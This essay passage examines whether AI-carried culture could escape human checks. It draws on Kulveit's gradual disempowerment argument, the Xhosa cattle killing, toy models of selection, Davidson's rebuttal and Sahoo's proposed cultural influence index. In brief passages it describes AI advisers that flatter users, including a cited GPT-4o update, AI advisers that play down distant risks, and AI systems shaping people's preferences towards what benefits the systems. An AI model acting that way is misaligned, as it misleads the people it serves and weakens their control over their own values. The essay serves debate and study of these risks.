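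The models' training data already contained human norms. A Claude agent that rewards generous partners may have learned to do so from human writing about fairness, or from accounts of this game. *CoopEval* (2026) found that models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or because so many texts discuss it. Training data is a less likely explanation for the naming game results, because populations also agreed on random six-character strings, for which there is no human convention. For norms about fairness or gender, the experiments show that interaction among agents can strengthen, weaken or reverse what models learned from people, but they do not show that agents can create such norms without human examples.

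There is much less evidence from agents in real use. To show cultural evolution on a network such as Moltbook, researchers would have to trace particular norms from agent to agent and distinguish them from norms that came from the agents' models or owners.

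## The argument that culture could stop depending on human survival

Norms that AI agents pass to one another don't need people to carry them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could remove an old limit on how much harm a culture can do. They describe a future in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden AI takeover. In their view, all three have served people fairly well partly because they depended on human work and thought, and may stop serving people once AI supplies both.

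### How the argument runs

Their account of culture follows Boyd and Richerson. Cultural variants have always needed human hosts, people who remember, care about and teach them. Some variants, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, spread because they help their hosts. Others spread by coercion or by exploiting people's weaknesses. The harm these could do was limited, because a variant that ruined its host community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others.

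AI could end culture's dependence on human survival, which is the reason for this limit. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but people still decided what to print, film and watch. AI systems can now write stories, pass them on and choose which ones people see, and Kulveit and colleagues think these systems could gradually replace people in all these roles. A variant that AI systems kept in circulation could then last even if it ruined everyone who adopted it. This does not show how likely anyone is to produce such a variant.

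The need for people to survive has never limited culture very strictly. Estimates from New Guinea suggest that groups fail slowly, and small families have spread across the world although they leave fewer descendants. Harm to individuals can limit a variant faster, since a person who starves stops teaching it and neighbours who see this may refuse to learn it. People also have to be willing to adopt a variant. If AI systems carried culture, a variant would depend less on the survival of people and their communities, but people's willingness would still matter wherever the variant needed their attention, money or votes.

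### Changed selection and faster change

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between AI changing which cultural variants succeed and AI changing how fast culture evolves. If AI systems write, forward and rank much of what people see, selection may favour variants that these systems easily understand and pass on, or that benefit the systems. Their early example is Sydney, the hostile Bing personality that later models could reproduce. The example is weak because people spread Sydney's conversations, and did so because they found them startling.

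Faster change could do harm even if people still did all the selecting. Suppose one person in a hundred believes a harmful rumour, its appeal gives it a content bias of 0.1, and people need a year to learn what it does. With ten rounds of copying in that year, the rumour reaches about 3 per cent of the population, but with a hundred rounds it reaches about 99 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change in this way by generating and testing far more variants than people can. Societies learned slowly to recognise spam and online radicalisation, and would have less time to learn about each new danger. Customs that took centuries to balance competing interests could also be replaced by something more immediately appealing.

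The two problems need different remedies. Slowing the spread of new content would give people time to learn a rumour's effects, but it wouldn't help if AI systems kept favouring variants that people would reject.

People have reasons to let AI into culture anyway. A chatbot can offer patience and affection at any hour, and AI can cheaply produce stories or lessons to suit one person's tastes. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it miss more of both. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but loses influence, much as many Indigenous artists in North America now reach wider audiences while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In the extreme outcome, AI systems maintain a culture that people can't understand or benefit from.

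### The Xhosa cattle killing

Kulveit, in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, illustrates culture's past dependence on human survival with a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a Xhosa girl named Nongqawuse prophesied that the dead would rise and bring healthy herds if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain. Kulveit writes that they killed about 400,000 cattle and that about 40,000 people starved. Nobody believes the prophecy today because, according to Kulveit, the belief died with the community it destroyed.

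The historian Peires gives the same two figures in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (1987) and adds that at least another 40,000 people left home in search of food. Peires also states that about 85 per cent of all Xhosa men took part. That number comes from a narrower calculation in *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986), which compares the male population of the seven most affected chiefdoms in January and December 1857 and counts as believers the men who had gone by December.

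Peires's account doesn't fit the claim that the belief ended because the people who held it died. Nongqawuse first set the resurrection for August 1856, and further disappointments followed in November, January, February and May. After each one, believers blamed those who had kept their cattle, which increased the pressure on them even though they had been right. By the end, about 80 per cent of the Xhosa were dead or homeless. But many believers survived, and they stopped killing cattle because the prophecy had failed too often and they had little left to kill.

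The wider tradition also survived the disaster. Between 1816 and 1819 a prophet named Nxele had told people to kill all their red cattle and destroy their corn, and had promised that the ancestors would return. Peires traces prophecies of a coming redeemer well into the twentieth century. The later prophecy he quotes foretells family quarrels followed by lasting peace, and contains no instruction to destroy food. This supports a more modest version of Kulveit's point, in which the hope survived but the ruinous instruction attached to it disappeared.

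The belief was only one cause of the ruin. A cattle disease had already killed about 100,000 animals, and the Xhosa had just lost a war against the British. According to Peires, only one chiefdom refused entirely to take part, and the disease had never reached its herds. Elsewhere, killing the cattle was a smaller sacrifice than it seems, because many people expected to lose them anyway.

A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that the Xhosa now number more than nine million and are a poor example of extinction. This fairly corrects the claim that the belief destroyed the people who held it. The argument does not need that claim, because a belief dies out when its holders abandon it, even if they survive. But this means people remain a check on ruinous ideas as long as they can see the results and change their minds.

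Kulveit also says that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle. This is probably right for the seven chiefdoms, although some men killed their herds only because relatives threatened them with spears. Voting offers little protection once a belief has changed what the voters want.

### The analogy with a virus

Kulveit compares harmful ideas to diseases. A pathogen's virulence is the harm it does to its host, and a pathogen that kills too quickly has little time to spread. In a simple model, an infected host passes the disease to b others per week, recovers at a rate of g per week and dies of it at a rate of v. One case then leads, on average, to

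b/(g + v)

new ones. Suppose g is 0.2. A mild strain with b = 0.6 and v = 0 causes 3 new cases. A harsher strain that makes people cough more, with b = 1.2 and v = 0.1, causes 4. A very deadly one with b = 1.5 and v = 0.8 causes only 1.5. Selection here favours the strain of middling virulence, so even complete dependence on a host doesn't make a pathogen harmless. Kulveit similarly thinks that the worst ideologies to have lasted are those that direct their harm at outsiders.

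The trade-off disappears for a species that the pathogen infects only occasionally. If a virus lives mainly in one animal and sometimes infects another, deaths in the second animal hardly affect the virus's spread. Kulveit fears that human deaths could likewise have little effect on the spread of a culture carried mainly by AIs.

This would happen by degrees. Let q be the share of a variant's new copies that people make, with AI systems making the rest. Suppose a new version harms people enough to halve their copying but leads AI systems to copy it 10 per cent more. Compared with the old version, it produces

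0.5q + 1.1(1 − q)

times as many copies. This is more than 1 only if q is below one sixth. While people do most of the copying, the harmful version loses. It wins once they do little of it, even if they never stop entirely.

A virus's main host can live without the species it occasionally infects, but AI systems currently depend on people to make their chips, run their power stations and pay for their use, which weakens the analogy. A culture that killed its human hosts would soon lose its machines as well. Kulveit's worst case would first require something like Critch's production web, an economy that can run without people.

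People can also examine an idea before accepting it, which they can't do with a virus. A variant that spreads well among AIs may persuade few people. One of Kulveit's readers argued that selection among AIs would favour whatever language models readily repeat, which could be very strange and have nothing to do with humans.

### Indifferent or hostile

Several readers thought Kulveit had given no argument for why culture that no longer depends on people would evolve to harm them. If a variant no longer needs people, selection stops protecting them, but it doesn't therefore favour variants that hurt them. In the formula above, a harmful version never gains on the old one unless AI systems are more likely to copy it. One reader pointed out that most of the world's ideas don't need Xhosa minds either, and nobody expects those ideas to evolve towards wiping out the Xhosa.

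The history of the Xhosa makes that comparison less reassuring than the reader intended. British colonial culture didn't depend on Xhosa minds, and its carriers wanted Xhosa land. After the cattle killing, the Cape government gave almost all the remaining Xhosa land to white settlers and its African clients. Indifference to people can therefore lead to great harm when they own something useful.

Kulveit expects something close to this. The essay treats mass self-destruction as less likely than variants that persuade people to act against their own interests in ways that spread the variant further. In the discussion, Kulveit says people might come to believe that AIs are humanity's rightful heirs and give them resources, retreat into machines that supply constant pleasure, or make sacrifices for an ideology that has supposedly solved morality. In these cases the harm to people helps the variant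 spread, so selection could favour that variant.

Another reader asked why the argument wouldn't apply equally to social media, where platforms already spread ideas whether or not the people who believe them prosper. The reader thought mild versions of the problem were likely, but put the chance of a catastrophic one at perhaps 10 per cent, assuming people had AI advisers that did what those people intended. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because people still write, share or pay for much of what spreads on social media.

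### Wealthy consumers

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and that this constraint will end once AI makes human labour obsolete. But he expects people to go on owning capital, which AI could invest for them. AIs might then produce most culture while people paid for it, so the AIs would have to offer what people wanted. An ideology that favoured human extinction would have to appeal to rich customers with a strong instinct to stay alive. Even culture that AIs made for each other would face some selection, because people would prefer to deal with AIs that were good for them.

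Davidson adds that people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, while others would copy those who flourished. Success bias would then work in people's favour, but it depends on visible differences. One of Kulveit's readers noted that people can notice when an idea harms a subgroup, but less easily when everyone holds the idea or the harm comes much later. Davidson doesn't consider the objection conclusive, and sets aside the possibility that AI pursues goals of its own.

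Kulveit replied that culture largely creates consumers' preferences, so whoever dominates the production of culture can influence what consumers ask for. As an example, Kulveit said that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, most of whom have very little money, influence American political debate and Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson answered that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his power and influence, and that culture would not select for an idea that left him constantly addicted to his phone.

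A small model shows what the two disagree about. Let x measure people's preferences, from 0 for what they would want from their own inclinations and experience to 1 for what the producers of culture would like them to want. Let c measure the culture on the same scale. If culture determines a share k of preferences, and consumer demand determines a share d of culture, then x = kc and c = dx + (1 − d). Together these give

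x = k(1 − d)/(1 − kd)

With k = 0.5 and d = 0.9, preferences settle at 0.09, close to people's own inclinations. If k rises to 0.9, they settle at 0.47, nearly halfway to what producers want, even though demand still determines 90 per cent of culture. Davidson in effect expects d to be close to 1, while Kulveit expects k to be close to 1.

Kulveit's reply therefore shows that wealth alone doesn't protect people, because their spending can reinforce preferences that culture gave them, but it doesn't show that k is high. Hunger, pain and the fear of death don't come from culture alone. In the eight-week experiment, a chatbot's covert arguments hardly changed people's opinions, though open persuasion did.

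Davidson also replied that people will own the AIs that produce culture. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf asked why people already produce clickbait, and imagined companies competing to use AI to make the most clickable content. Human ownership would not be very reassuring if shareholders cared only about clicks.

A participant in the same discussion gave a better reason for optimism. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who attacked their privileges, partly because no writer on their side was as witty. If AI makes engaging writing easy to produce, the 1 per cent of AIs that work for groups in favour of human control could write as entertainingly as the other 99 per cent, and readers could choose what to read based on its content. In the model, this would raise d.

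### Advice from AI

Davidson also argues that truthful AI advisers would warn political leaders and company heads before they lost control, and could help them coordinate. Because the process is gradual, people could study it and respond as it developed. One reply was that leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers when better ones are available.

Davidson then made a stronger case for the other side. Customers may prefer AIs that flatter them and their political faction, so companies may stop selling AIs that give unwelcome warnings. The AIs might remain accurate about anything people can check while playing down distant risks. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering was a small precedent for part of this, though users and testers quickly noticed the change. Davidson found the case more convincing than expected, but still guessed that everyone losing power despite well-aligned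 AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Advisers have another limitation if Kulveit is right about preferences. A person who has come to believe that AIs deserve the future may ask an adviser how to hand it over to them, and an adviser that only does what its user wants will help. To protect people from such a change in their preferences, an adviser would have to question their goals as well as serve them, and people would have to want an adviser that does this.

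### Measuring and preventing "memetic capture"

In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) bases a proposal for regulation on this argument. Sahoo uses the title term for a process in which AI takes over making, choosing, passing on and questioning culture, until culture no longer serves people and they can't recognise what has happened. Sahoo expects boycotts and elections to be insufficient because people judge a culture partly by preferences it has given them.

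The proposed Cultural Human Influence Index is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Production | 1 minus the AI-made share of the attention people give to culture |
| Selection | Share of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight, weighted by audience |
| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with people, not AI |
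| Diversity | Variety of AI-made culture divided by the variety of human-made culture, up to a maximum of 1 |

These scores measure how much people do, not how well culture serves them. The production score falls when a novelist uses AI to write exactly the book they had in mind, and rises when someone writes clickbait by hand. The diversity score uses Shannon entropy, which depends on how evenly items are spread over categories, not on what the categories are. If human culture were evenly divided among four value systems and AI-made culture among four completely different ones, the diversity score would be a perfect 1. None of the scores measures whether a variant harms people or could survive without them.

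The index could also miss gradual change. Regulators would have to investigate when any score fell by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months. If that number were 5, a score could fall by 4 points a year, or 40 in a decade, without triggering this rule. Sahoo also proposes warning levels and a minimum diversity score, which could catch such a decline if they were set high enough.

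Citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minority cultures, would set the weights and issue binding mandates in 18-month cycles. Regulators would turn the mandates into rules for AI companies. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI, companion apps would not be allowed to exploit loneliness to keep people using them, and outside auditors would check the cultural mix of training data. New classes of cultural AI would need approval before release, and an international body would coordinate the rules.

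A government could adopt some of this fairly easily, especially the disclosure rule. The participation score would be harder, because it requires surveys and logs from people's devices. Approval by class is also awkward for general-purpose chatbots, since a user can turn one into a companion or a moral adviser without the company releasing anything new. Sahoo acknowledges that many states lack the capacity for such a system and that organised interests could capture the assemblies.

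Kulveit's point about the Xhosa vote also applies to the assemblies, because AI may already have influenced their members' preferences. To address this, Sahoo would have the assemblies decide before a new kind of system is released, but it is too late to do that for chatbots already in wide use. Sahoo accepts that a community might freely choose more AI-made culture, and sees no clean way to both respect that choice and prevent capture.

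### What would count as evidence

Researchers could look for changes in which cultural variants succeed by comparing what AI systems pass on with what people choose from the same material. If the variants that spread were mostly ones people would have passed over, AI would be changing selection. If both favoured the same variants but these spread sooner, only the speed of their spread would have changed.

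The argument would also gain support if a norm or persona lasted through several generations of models without anyone promoting it, especially if it harmed its users' finances or health. The spiral personas don't meet this standard, because enthusiasts carried them from one model to another.

Records of chatbot use could show how often people ask what they ought to do or value, and how often they accept an answer they at first resisted. Frequent questions alone wouldn't show deference, since people may consult several sources and then decide for themselves. A better test would be to assign people at random to chatbots with different values for a year or more, then move them all to the same one. If their values drifted towards those of their first chatbot and stayed there after the switch, k would be too high for Davidson's argument to hold. If their values hardly changed, or soon changed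 back, Kulveit's reply would look weaker.

The most informative cases would be ones where AI systems kept recommending a practice after it had visibly hurt the people who took it up. If others kept adopting it, harm to people would have failed to limit its spread in at least one case. If they dropped it despite the continued recommendations, people would still be selecting which practices last.
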